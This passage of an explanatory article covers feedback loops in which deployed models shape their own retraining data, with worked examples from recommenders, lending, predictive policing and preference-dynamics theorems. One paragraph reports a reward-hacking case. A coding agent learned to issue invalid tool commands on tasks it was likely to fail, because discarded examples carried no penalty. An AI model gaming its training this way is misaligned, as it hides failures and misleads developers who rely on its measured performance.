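# Feedback loops in deployed AI systems: how model outputs shape the data that later retrains them

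## What is a feedback loop between a model and its training data?

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's outputs alter the data that later train the same model or its successor. For example, a video service's model predicts which clips a viewer will click, the service shows those clips, the viewer clicks some of them, and the clicks go into the next round of training. The service never showed the clips that the model ranked low, so the new data contain nothing about them. Similar loops occur in advertising, lending, policing, navigation and hospital care, and more recently in the text and code that language models produce. Their effects vary widely between fields, largely because the outputs enter the data in different ways.

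### From training to retraining

A predictive model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train one, engineers collect past cases. Each case has features, meaning the facts available beforehand, and a label, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict: a click, a repaid loan, a death. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The finished model then goes into use, or "deployment". New cases arrive with features but no label yet, the model returns a score for each, and a person or a program acts on the score. The operator logs the case, the action and, once it is known, the outcome. These logs are deployment data. After an hour or a year the operator trains again with the logs included and swaps the new model in, and the cycle starts over:

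train → deploy → act on the predictions → log what follows → retrain

Textbook training assumes that the data come from a fixed source that the model does not affect. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) points out that actions based on the model's predictions can break that assumption. From the second round of training onward, the data may already reflect the effects of those actions.

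Some operators repeat the cycle very quickly. The software company Cursor runs a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Rolling out a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, according to Jain (2025) in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users, trains its live-stream advertising model continually on streaming logs, according to *TAGR* (2026). A bank's cycle is much slower, since it may wait years to find out which borrowers default.

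### Selection, influence and authorship

A logged case can be written as a pair (x, y), where x is the features and y is the label. A model's output can affect whether the pair is recorded (selection), change x or y in the world (influence), or itself become x or y (authorship).

Selection can create a feedback loop even if nobody's behaviour changes. When a bank refuses a loan, it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, so that person's pair has no y, and the next model trains only on people whom the previous one approved. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) lists hiring and policing as further cases. Employers learn about the skills of the candidates they hired, and police record crime in the neighbourhoods they patrol.

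A model can even learn to exploit the gap during training. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which its coding agent, Composer, issued an invalid command to a tool. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

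A navigation app can influence the traffic it predicts. The app predicts that a side road will be fastest, enough drivers take it, and the road jams. The app correctly logs the travel time of every trip, but those times describe traffic that its prediction helped to create. Influence can also change a model's input features. Borrowers who work out how a bank scores them may open extra credit lines, which improves their score but not their ability to repay.

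In authorship, the model's output itself becomes training data, without anyone having to react to it. For example, someone asks a chatbot for a product description and posts it on a web page, and a developer later collects that page as training text for a new model. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) formalised this case in *Data Feedback Loops*, where a system records interactions with one model as history and a later developer scrapes them as training data. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) observes that new models now learn from "a public record already altered by earlier generators and filters". The bank would be doing the equivalent if it filled in the missing repayments with its own predictions and then trained on those.

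One product can use several routes at once. A Tab suggestion that stays hidden is neither accepted nor rejected (selection), while an accepted suggestion becomes part of the code that the model reads next (authorship). In a recommender, selection and influence are hard to separate because the same feed decides what a user can click and may also change what the user likes. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) calls the system's choice of limited content a "filter bubble" and the change in the user's interest under repeated exposure an "echo chamber".

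This three-way split is coarser than the ones in the research literature. Pagan and colleagues distinguish five types of loop, based on which part of the decision process the decision feeds back into. Fybish and Susnjak, who synthesise 84 works on performative prediction (prediction that influences the outcome or population it is about), adopt these five types and list strategic behaviour alongside them.

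| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up at all | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Selection |
| ML model | Which outcomes get recorded | Refused borrowers leave no repayment record | Selection |
| Individual | The person | A news feed shifts a reader's opinion | Influence |
| Feature | The measured facts about the person | A repaid loan raises a credit score | Influence |
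| Outcome | The outcome itself | A higher interest rate pushes a borrower into default | Influence |
| Adversarial | The person or the measured facts, on purpose | A borrower opens credit lines to raise a score | Influence |

Most rows fit fairly easily, but the feature loop is harder to classify. Pagan and colleagues include viewing time among the features, and viewing time depends on what the system shows even if the viewer's interests don't change, so this loop involves at least as much selection as influence. The sampling loop also involves some of both, since the speakers leave in reaction to bad service.

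These taxonomies have no category for authorship, in which a model's outputs themselves become training data. They were developed for systems that make decisions about individuals, where the label comes from a real-world outcome some time after the decision. The closest match in Fybish and Susnjak's account is a loop in which a model's predictions serve as inputs to its later predictions. Authorship is the most obvious route for feedback in generative models, which seems reason enough to keep it as a separate category.

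### Self-reinforcing and self-defeating loops

A feedback loop is self-reinforcing if raising the prediction, with everything else about the case held fixed, makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if it makes that outcome less likely. A bank that predicts default and therefore charges a higher interest rate makes default more likely. A navigation app that predicts a road will be fast and sends drivers there makes the road slow.

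Fybish and Susnjak give medical examples of both kinds, which they call "self-fulfilling" and "self-negating". A prediction that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. A prediction that a patient will soon be back in hospital can prompt follow-up care that prevents the return.

The direction of a feedback loop does not determine whether it is desirable. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can spend more on those students. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) notes that the schools intend to affect the outcome and hope the prediction will turn out wrong. The older terms "positive" and "negative" feedback can confuse direction with desirability. In systems theory, a positive loop amplifies change and a negative one dampens it, but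 Pagan and colleagues found authors using "negative" for a loop that increases reoffending because the result is bad.

Selective data collection can also be mistaken for self-reinforcement. If police patrol where a model predicts crime, they will record more crime there whether or not crime has increased, and the next model will have more evidence of crime in the same neighbourhood.

### Ordinary drift

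Data change for many reasons unrelated to a model, such as aging populations, changing tastes and new products. Engineers call any change in the process that generates the data "drift". Fybish and Susnjak separate exogenous drift, which comes from outside, from endogenous drift, which comes from the model's own deployment. Drift is exogenous if the data would have changed in the same way with the model switched off. A log of cases and outcomes is not enough by itself to tell the two apart, because both kinds of drift appear as the same shift in the numbers.

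The distinction matters when deciding whether to retrain on recent data. Retraining is the usual remedy for ordinary drift because recent data are closer to present conditions. In a feedback loop, though, recent data are also the data the model has influenced most.

Retraining creates a feedback loop only when the model's outputs affect the data it is retrained on. An engineer can retrain a rain forecasting model every night on the day's measurements without creating a loop, because the forecasts don't affect the rain. Pagan and colleagues make the same distinction for loops in which decisions determine which cases enter the data set. If a case enters regardless of the decision, retraining doesn't create that kind of loop.

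### Measuring a model on 1,000 cases

Researchers studying these loops often use three measures, which can be defined with a small invented example. Suppose a hospital model estimates the risk that each of 1,000 patients will deteriorate within a day, and it gives only three different scores.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Label 1 (deteriorated) | Label 0 (did not) | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
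| 40% | 150 | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| 10% | 250 | 25 | 225 | 10% |
| 2.5% | 600 | 15 | 585 | 2.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Say the hospital sounds an alarm for everyone in the top row. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the model flags as positive. Here it is 90 out of 900, or 10%. People often confuse this with the share of alarms that are false, which is 90 out of 150, or 60%.

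The AUC (area under the curve) measures ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The patient who deteriorated has the higher score in 63,225 of them and the same score in 19,800, so the AUC is (63,225 + 9,900) / 90,000, or about 0.81.

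Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The first and last columns match in all three rows, so this model is perfectly calibrated. If it had returned 80%, 20% and 5% for the same patients, the ranking and the AUC would be identical, but every probability would be twice the observed frequency. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, warns about this combination because any decision that depends on the absolute risk will go wrong.

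All three measures use the labels as recorded. Suppose nurses respond to the 150 alarms and prevent 30 of the 60 deteriorations. With the model's scores unchanged, the observed frequency in the top row drops to 20%, so the model appears to overstate the risk by a factor of two. The false positive rate rises to 120 out of 930, about 13%.

### How the concern entered machine learning

The general worry is much older than machine learning. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) traces it to work on economic forecasting by Morgenstern in 1928 and Merton in 1948. An early detailed treatment in machine learning, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2013), described how Microsoft's search engine, Bing, placed advertisements. A model estimated the probability of a click for each eligible advertisement in each position on the page. The system multiplied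 that estimate by the advertiser's bid and used the resulting scores to decide which advertisements appeared and where. Users could click only on what appeared, so the scores shaped the data for training later models.

Bottou and colleagues distinguished this training loop from two slower ones. In one, users who see too many irrelevant advertisements learn to ignore them or go elsewhere. In the other, advertisers adjust their bids to the returns they get. Bottou and colleagues analysed these loops by unrolling them in time. Within a single page view, causes run in one direction, from query to scores to advertisements to clicks. The loop appears only when the advertisements and clicks on one page affect what the same user does on the next. Unrolled, it becomes a long chain that ordinary causal methods can handle. Most of their analysis still treats page views as independent trials, an assumption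 they acknowledge holds only up to a point and needs constant checking.

In 2015, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, brought feedback loops to the attention of working engineers. "Technical debt" is a software metaphor for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. The paper counts feedback loops as a form of "analysis debt" because when a model influences its own future behaviour, its makers have trouble predicting that behaviour before they release it.

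In what Sculley and colleagues call a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. They considered this laborious to analyse but at least a recognisable statistical problem, which can be reduced by adding some randomisation to the system's actions. They were more worried about hidden loops, in which two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one model may pick the products on a web page while another picks the reviews beside them. Improving the first changes what users click, which changes the data for the second. The two systems may even belong to different companies. If two investment firms each run a model of the stock market, a bug in one model can alter prices and trades, and therefore the other model's data, but neither firm's logs would contain the whole cycle. Both kinds of loop are harder to detect when they build up gradually,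 as they may when the operator seldom updates the model.

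## How does choosing what people see distort the data a recommender learns from?

Even if users' tastes never change (the next section covers what happens when they do), a recommender can distort its deployment data just by selecting what people see. This effect is called exposure bias. If a user never clicked an item, the user may have disliked it or may never have seen it. Exposure bias often comes with popularity bias, in which the recommender shows a few popular items very often and most others hardly at all. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes how such biases grow through the feedback loop, as unbalanced data lead to biased recommendations, which make the next batch of data more unbalanced.

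### An unlucky start

Suppose two clips, A and B, both have a true click rate of 10%. A recommender shows each clip 20 times, then always shows the one with the higher average click rate so far, a rule researchers call "greedy". By chance, A gets 3 clicks in its first 20 views and B gets 1.

| Total views logged | Estimated rate of A | Estimated rate of B | Views of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15% | 5% | 20 |
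| 1,040 | about 10.1% | 5% | 20 |
| 1,000,040 | about 10.0% | 5% | 20 |

A's estimate soon falls to its true value, but that is still twice B's estimate. The recommender will show B again only if A's average drops below 5%. This could happen if A went 41 views in a row without a click, which has a probability of 0.9⁴¹, or about 1.3%. Including all the other ways it could happen, the probability is about 3%, so there is about a 97% chance that the recommender never shows B again.

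Collecting more data doesn't fix this because all the new data are about A. B has still been shown only 20 times, so its estimated click rate stays as uncertain as before. The model would keep showing A even if viewers actually preferred B, because B's true click rate no longer affects the data. Checking the model against its own logs won't reveal the problem. The model predicts a 10% click rate for A, and 10% of viewers click, so it looks perfectly calibrated.

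If B had been lucky instead, the recommender would have shown it more and its average would have come down. So the recommender tends to correct overestimates but not underestimates. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that for a broad class of selection rules, including the greedy one, this asymmetry makes the estimate for every option too low on average. In the paper's simplest case, the system tries each of two options once, then tries whichever did better once more. If both true rates are 50%, the average estimate for each option is 43.75%.

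A longer trial period helps less than one might expect. According to an exercise in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), an option can disappear for good if it is only somewhat behind when the initial trials end, even if it succeeded in some of them.

Real recommenders rarely treat items as unrelated, though. If the model uses features of the clips, clicks on similar clips also change its estimate for B, which can lead it to show B. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when greedy choice succeeds in such settings. Roughly, it succeeds if knowing any inferior option's true rate is enough to establish that the option is inferior. This holds, for example, for two options whose rates add up to a known total. They find that greedy choice fails in almost all instances of several common problem types, but can work when a simple formula links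 features to clicks and the users are diverse enough.

The general remedy is exploration, which means deliberately showing something other than what the model currently rates best, in order to learn. A less wasteful method is to start with optimistic estimates. If we add 5 imaginary clicks and 10 imaginary views to each clip, A starts at 8/30 (27%) and B at 6/30 (20%). After about 20 more views, A will typically have dropped below 20%, and the recommender will show B again. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, show that the risk of permanent lock-in falls exponentially as the amount of imaginary data grows, although it never reaches zero. They argue that over a limited period, such as a product launch, a small risk of lock-in can do less harm than constant exploration.

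Using several different systems may also help, since an option that one system drops may do well in another. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, similarly argue that employers who all use one hiring algorithm tend to favour familiar types of candidate over new ones.

### Patrols that find crime where they look

Always showing the leader is an extreme rule, but a milder one that still gives the less favoured option some attention can have the same result. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) found this in a study of software that uses crime records to decide where to send police.

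In their model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B, and the share of red balls is the software's estimate of A's share of all crime. Each day has three steps:

1. The software draws a ball at random and sends the officer to the matching area.
2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. The drawn ball goes back into the urn. If the officer found a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in too.

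Crime in the area without the officer never enters the data.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random, and its distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the split will probably settle near 60/40, even though the crime rates are equal.

Now suppose the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. With n_A red and n_B black balls, the probability that the next ball added is black is

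11 n_B / (10 n_A + 11 n_B).

If the urn starts with equal numbers of each color, the chance that the next ball added is black is 11/21, or 52.4%. This is also the share of patrols that B would get if patrols were proportional to crime. But the odds of adding a black ball are always 1.1 times the odds of drawing one, so once black balls make up 52.4% of the urn, more than 52.4% of the new ones are black, and their share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols, with probability 1.

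The proof describes the limit, and with rates this close the urn approaches it extremely slowly. If the urn started with 50 balls of each colour and there were no random fluctuations, it would reach a 90/10 split only after more than a trillion recorded crimes. Discarding old records makes the process much faster, because recent finds then always carry a lot of weight. Many systems do this by training on a window of recent data.

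Ensign and colleagues included this kind of forgetting in a simulation of drug policing in Oakland, California, by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Police had recorded 609 incidents in the area with the most records and 7 in another area chosen at random, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimated actual drug use was 3.69 and 2.36 incidents per day, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. Patrols in proportion to drug use would have sent 61.0% of officers to the first area, but in the urn model its share moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days. The same happened when the second area was instead the one with the second-most records, although the first area's share in proportion to drug use was then 56.7%.

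Reports from residents reduce the problem because they arrive no matter where the officer is. If reports and police finds count equally, the formula in the paper (which leaves out forgetting) gives the first area about 66% of patrols in the 61.0% case, which is still wrong but far below 100%.

The proposed correction discards some of the finds. After finding a crime, the software draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two balls have different colours. Suppose 90% of patrols go to A and both areas have a crime rate of 10%. In 100 days, the officer finds about 9 crimes in A and 1 in B. The software keeps 10% of the finds from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves an average of about 0.9 from each, so the data now show equal rates. Giving finds less weight the more often their area is patrolled has the same effect, and is a form of propensity weighting, which a later section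 covers. Both versions need at least some patrols in each area, so neither could help clip B, which the recommender has stopped showing.

The model assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, that residents report it at its true rate, and that patrols don't deter anyone. Ensign and colleagues call the assumption about true rates crucial and cite evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. If that assumption fails, they expect the runaway loop to remain, but the correction might stop working. They also tried the correction on the prediction model of PredPol, a commercial product, in 300 simulated runs of a year each. The correction kept the allocation of patrols around the correct shares, though still with some noise, whereas the uncorrected allocation varied wildly between runs.

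### Recommendations that make users more alike

A recommender chooses among thousands of items for many users at once, which is hard to analyse with an urn model. Researchers have mostly used simulations instead, partly because few of them can experiment on a live platform. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items appeared at each step, and each user chose one item based on its position in the recommended list and a good but imperfect estimate of how much they would enjoy it. Tenth place in the list carried about 16% of the weight of first place.

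They compared four ordinary recommenders with one that ranked items at random and an "ideal" one that was given every user's true tastes. In one condition, each recommender trained once, after 50 steps. In the other, it trained after 10 steps and again at each of the remaining 90, so it kept learning from choices it had influenced. They averaged the results over ten simulated worlds.

Chaney and colleagues measured similarity by pairing each user with the user most similar to them according to the recommender, then dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. For instance, two users with ten items each and five in common score 5/15, or 33%. People with similar tastes should like similar things, so the study compared these scores with those under the ideal recommender. After a single training, similarity rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned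 to it. With repeated training, it kept rising under all four ordinary recommenders, without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed their choices. Users who became more similar to their partners also tended to enjoy their choices less, relative to the ideal. This is a correlation across users, so it doesn't establish how much the loop itself reduced their enjoyment.

In *T-RECS* (2021), Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues rebuilt the simulation from its published description and ran it 400 times per recommender. Their results were qualitatively similar to the original ones, including the much larger effect of repeated training. But in a companion paper, *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021), the same group reports that the result depends on how one pairs the users. When they paired users by true tastes, a change to one line of code out of hundreds, two of the recommenders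 made users less similar than the ideal one did.

This is a serious problem for the claim about similar users. A recommender gives similar lists to users it estimates to be similar, so pairing users by those estimates will tend to find overlap. It's less of a problem for the original paper's second result, that all four ordinary recommenders made randomly paired users more alike than the ideal one did.

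### Popular films and minority users

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million real film ratings from the MovieLens website. The ratings came from 4,331 men and 1,709 women, with women contributing about a quarter of them. The researchers then ran 20 rounds of simulation. In each round, they trained an algorithm on the data and used it to recommend films. Simulated users picked films from their lists, and the researchers added these picks to the data with estimated ratings.

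With all three algorithms tested, the recommended films became more popular on average from round to round, and fewer different films appeared across all users' lists. The basic mechanism is averaging. If the data contain D ratings and K new ones arrive for films that are more popular than the data's average by θ, that average rises by Kθ/(D + K). It keeps rising as long as the algorithm recommends films more popular than the average in its data.

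The mix of genres in women's profiles moved further from its starting point than the mix in men's profiles did. It also moved towards the initial mix of the whole population, which mostly reflected men's ratings. Mansoury and colleagues stress that these are changes in the recorded profiles, not in what anyone likes. The simulated users chose purely by position in the list, regardless of taste, so the simulation probably overstates the speed of the drift.

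A newer simulation, in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), lets users ignore the recommender some of the time. It used Amazon purchases and listening histories from the music site Last.fm to test eight algorithms, which retrained monthly for two simulated years. Concentration was measured with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items are equally popular and approaches 1 if a few items account for all purchases or plays. On the Amazon data, concentration generally rose as users followed more recommendations. For the most extreme algorithm, it rose from 0.71 when users ignored the recommendations to 0.95 when they always followed them. On the Last.fm data, the changes were small, and one algorithm directed more listening to obscure artists. So popularity bias grows in some of these loops, but how much depends on the algorithm and the market.

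Barlacchi and colleagues also found that each simulated user's consumption became less varied over time. But this happened at every level of reliance on the recommender, so the users' tendency to favour items they had chosen before may explain much of it.

### Separating the recommender's influence from users' own ratings

Chaney and colleagues warn that public data sets such as MovieLens already contain the effects of a recommender, and that algorithms similar to that recommender will look better on them than they should. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to remove such effects afterwards, using only the final table of ratings:

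observed ratings = true ratings + ratings due to the recommender

This can't be solved without further assumptions, since any rating could belong to either part. Sinha and colleagues assume that the recommender suggests items similar to those a user has already rated, that users accept suggestions with a constant probability, and that each pass through the loop has a smaller effect than the last. They also assume that users' average ratings and the overall size of each item's ratings stay roughly the same.

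They then use singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits a table into patterns, each with a strength. Under their assumptions, a pattern with true strength s appears in the observed table with strength s/(1 − αs²), where α is between 0 and 1 and reflects how readily users accept suggestions. Solving for s recovers the true strength. The loop amplifies strong patterns more than weak ones, so the correction shrinks them more. With α = 1, for example, an observed strength of 2 becomes 0.78, while 0.5 becomes 0.41.

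From the gap between observed and corrected ratings, they estimate what share of ratings the recommender affected:

| Data set | Estimated share affected |
|---|---|
| Jester (jokes, no recommender) | 4–5% |
| MusicLab, download counts hidden | 11% |
| MusicLab, download counts visible | 15% |
| Netflix | 27% |
| MovieLens, three versions of increasing size | 28%, 30%, 38% |

The order is encouraging, since the site without a recommender scores lowest and visible download counts raise the score. The percentages are less reliable because the data sets differ in size and in the number of ratings per item, and nobody knows which individual ratings the Netflix or MovieLens recommenders caused. Sinha and colleagues interpret the lower Netflix score as a sign that its recommender matched users' tastes better, but users may instead have followed its recommendations less, and the method can't distinguish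 between these explanations.

The 30% figure is for the same MovieLens collection that Mansoury and colleagues later used, but without films with fewer than 50 ratings. If it's roughly right, the "initial preferences" in their simulation were already heavily influenced by a recommender. The method also assumes that this influence is small enough for its repeated effects to add up to a finite total, so it doesn't apply to runaway loops like the one in the urn.

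## When does recommendation drive a user's interests to extremes?

The recommenders in the previous section changed the data while users' tastes stayed fixed. If tastes also respond to what people see, the loop can change the user too. Jiang and colleagues gave one of the earliest mathematical treatments of this case. They conclude that the user's own reactions determine whether an interest becomes extreme, while the recommender mostly affects how quickly that happens. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that an already strong interest keeps growing each time the recommender shows something that matches it.

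### One user and one recommender

The model has four parts, which change over time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

- μ_t(a) is the user's interest in item a, a number that is positive if the user is interested and negative if not. An item can be a single clip or a whole category, such as football videos.
- a_t is the recommendation, the list of items that the user sees at step t.
- c_t is the feedback, such as which of those items the user clicked.
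- θ_t is the state of the recommender's internal model, which it uses to choose a_t.

After each step, the recommender computes θ_{t+1} from θ_t, a_t and c_t, as any system that learns from clicks does. Here the user changes too, so μ_{t+1} can depend on μ_t, a_t and c_t. The recommender observes the clicks but never μ_t.

This lets Jiang and colleagues separate the filter bubble (how θ_t leads to a narrow selection a_t) from the echo chamber (how exposure changes μ_t to μ_{t+1}). To study the echo chamber alone, they replace the recommender's choices with a single item shown forever, so they only need to track one number, μ_t.

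They measure how far a user's interests have moved by the distance

‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = √( Σ_a (μ_t(a) − μ_0(a))² ).

Interests are weakly degenerate if, with probability 1,

lim sup ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞ as t → ∞,

and strongly degenerate if, with probability 1,

lim ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞ as t → ∞.

Under weak degeneracy, the distance from the user's initial interests repeatedly exceeds any given limit, but the user may return to the starting point in between. Under strong degeneracy, the distance eventually stays above any given limit. Growing dislike counts as degeneracy just as growing interest does.

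### The linear case

In the simplest version there is no randomness, and each showing changes interest by a linear rule:

μ_{t+1} = (1 + k)μ_t + b.

If k = 0, interest moves by b each time, so μ_t = μ_0 + bt. Otherwise there is one value that the rule leaves unchanged, μ* = −b/k, and the solution is

μ_t = μ* + (μ_0 − μ*)(1 + k)^t.

The gap between the user's interest and μ* is therefore multiplied by 1 + k at every showing. Here is what happens when b = 0 (so that μ* = 0) and interest starts at 1:

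| k | Interest after 1, 2 and 3 showings | After 50 showings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1, 1.21, 1.33 | 117 | Explodes |
| −0.1 | 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 | 0.005 | Settles at μ* |
| −1.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.13 | almost 0 | Overshoots, then settles at μ* |
| −2 | −1, 1, −1 | 1 | Alternates forever |
| −2.1 | −1.1, 1.21, −1.33 | 117 | Swings ever more widely |

So interest stays bounded if −2 ≤ k < 0. If k is positive or below −2, interest diverges unless it starts exactly at μ*. Jiang and colleagues call the case below −2 weakly degenerate, but by their definition it is strongly degenerate, because the distance from the starting point tends to infinity even though interest keeps changing sign.

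### Two theorems

Real reactions involve chance, so the general model adds a random term:

μ_{t+1} = μ_t + f(μ_t, ξ_t),

where the ξ_t are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Let F(μ, x) be the probability that the change is at most x when interest is μ, and let f̄(μ) be the average change, or drift.

**Theorem 1 (weak degeneracy).** Suppose F is continuous at (μ, 0) for every μ, and there is a threshold μ° such that F(μ, 0) < 1 for all μ ≥ μ° and F(μ, 0) > 0 for all μ ≤ μ°. Then interest is weakly degenerate.

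In words, above the threshold there is always some chance that interest rises, and below it there is always some chance that interest falls. The proof considers any interval from −B to B. By continuity, there is a small positive number ε such that, from anywhere in the interval, interest moves outwards by at least ε with probability at least ε. About B/ε such moves in a row take it out of the interval. Such a run may be very unlikely, but its probability has a fixed minimum and it has infinitely many chances to occur, so interest leaves the interval with probability 1, however large B is.

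**Theorem 2 (strong degeneracy).** Suppose also that no single change exceeds some constant c in size, and that for some ε > 0 the drift f̄(μ) is above ε for all sufficiently large μ and below −ε for all sufficiently negative μ. Then μ_t tends to +∞ or −∞ with probability 1.

The proof splits the movement of interest into drift and random fluctuations. The fluctuations are bounded and have zero mean given the past, so their sum grows more slowly than the number of showings. Beyond B, the drift adds at least ε per showing, so it eventually outweighs the fluctuations unless interest first falls back inside the interval. If B is large enough, each exit from the interval has a probability of more than a half of being permanent. Theorem 1 ensures that interest always leaves again after a return, so the number of returns is finite.

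Theorem 1 assumes very little, but Theorem 2 assumes much of its conclusion, because it requires extreme interests to keep becoming more extreme at a rate that never fades.

### From mild interest to near-certain clicks

For their simulations, Jiang and colleagues use a specific rule. The user clicks an item with probability φ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), so an interest of 0 gives a 50% chance. Interest then moves by +δ after a click and −δ after a showing without one. The drift is

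f̄(μ) = δφ(μ) − δ(1 − φ(μ)) = δ·tanh(μ/2).

If δ is positive, positive interests drift upwards and negative ones drift downwards. The upward drift is more than δ/2 when the click probability is above 75%, and the downward drift is more than δ/2 when it is below 25%, so both theorems apply.

We can also work out how fast this happens. Treating time as continuous and following only the drift, interest grows from μ_0 to μ_1 in

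(2/δ)·ln[ sinh(μ_1/2) / sinh(μ_0/2) ]

showings. With δ = 0.01 and a starting interest of 0.5, this gives:

| Interest | Click probability | Showings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 145 |
| 2 | 88% | 307 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 635 |

Nobody watches one clip 635 times, but a heavy user could easily see that many videos from one category.

Chance has much effect on the direction of a user's interest only when the starting interest, μ_0, is near zero. The probability that interest eventually runs upwards rather than downwards is approximately Φ(μ_0/√δ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50% for a starting interest of 0 and 84% for 0.1. From 0.5, the chance of ending up at the opposite extreme is only about 3 in 10 million. So the simulated user's mild initial leanings nearly always grow to the corresponding extremes, provided the recommender keeps showing the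 items.

### When clicks reduce interest

In the simulations, δ differs between items and is drawn at random from −0.01 to 0.01, so about half the items have a negative δ. For these items, a click lowers the user's interest and being shown the item without clicking raises it, as might happen with a joke that is funny only once. These items fail the condition of Theorem 2, because the drift δ·tanh(μ/2) points back towards zero from both sides. Jiang and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that, by Theorem 2, interest in every item tends to plus or minus infinity.

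The conclusion fails as well. With steps of size h = |δ|, the long-run share of showings at which interest equals x is proportional to

cosh(x/2)·e^(−x²/(2h)),

which is close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of √h. For h = 0.01 that is 0.1, so the click probability spends about two thirds of the time between 47.5% and 52.5%. Interest keeps returning to zero forever.

Yet these items still satisfy Theorem 1 and are weakly degenerate, because a long enough run of luck can always carry interest past any limit. Starting from zero, however, interest would take more than 10²³ showings on average to reach even 1. An interest that moved up or down by 0.01 on the toss of a fair coin would also be weakly degenerate, although it involves no feedback. We can therefore predict almost nothing about what will happen to a user in practice from weak degeneracy alone.

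The mistake doesn't overturn the paper's conclusion about the user as a whole. The distance ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ covers all items, so it grows without limit if the recommender keeps showing even one item with a positive δ. But the mistake does mean that the sign of δ matters more than the paper suggests, and psychology gives reasons to expect both signs. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt et al., 2022) reviews experiments on both effects. In one, people saw pictures of made-up products in various proportions, and each extra exposure raised the attractiveness of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. In another, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. These experiments were short, so they don't show which effect dominates after months of recommendations.

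### Interests with a ceiling

Curmei and colleagues also object that unbounded interest in one type of content isn't a plausible prediction. Jiang and colleagues partly anticipate this objection in an appendix. If interest is measured on a bounded scale, they map the scale onto the whole number line and apply the same definitions there. For example, a click probability p between 0 and 1 becomes ln(p/(1 − p)), which ranges from −∞ to +∞. Degeneracy then means that the click probability gets arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

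This answers the complaint about infinity, but Curmei and colleagues have a more practical one. They also doubt any model in which people end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time. So the useful question is whether interest approaches the end of its scale or stops short of it, and models with bounded interests differ on this.

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) presents a model in which recommendations can drive a user's interests to extremes. The model represents the user's tastes and each item as arrows of length 1, and the user's affinity for an item is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. Each time the user sees an item, their arrow turns towards it if they like it and away from it if they don't, by an amount proportional to the affinity. If the recommender always shows the same item, the two arrows end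 up pointing in exactly the same or opposite directions. With a step size of 0.1, an affinity that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.74 after 25 showings and 0.996 after 50. Dean and Morgenstern note that boredom would instead create a negative feedback loop.

A user who stays attached to their original views stops earlier. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model a reader whose opinion o lies between −1 and 1 and who receives articles with a position p of either −1 or +1. In one of their examples, the opinion follows

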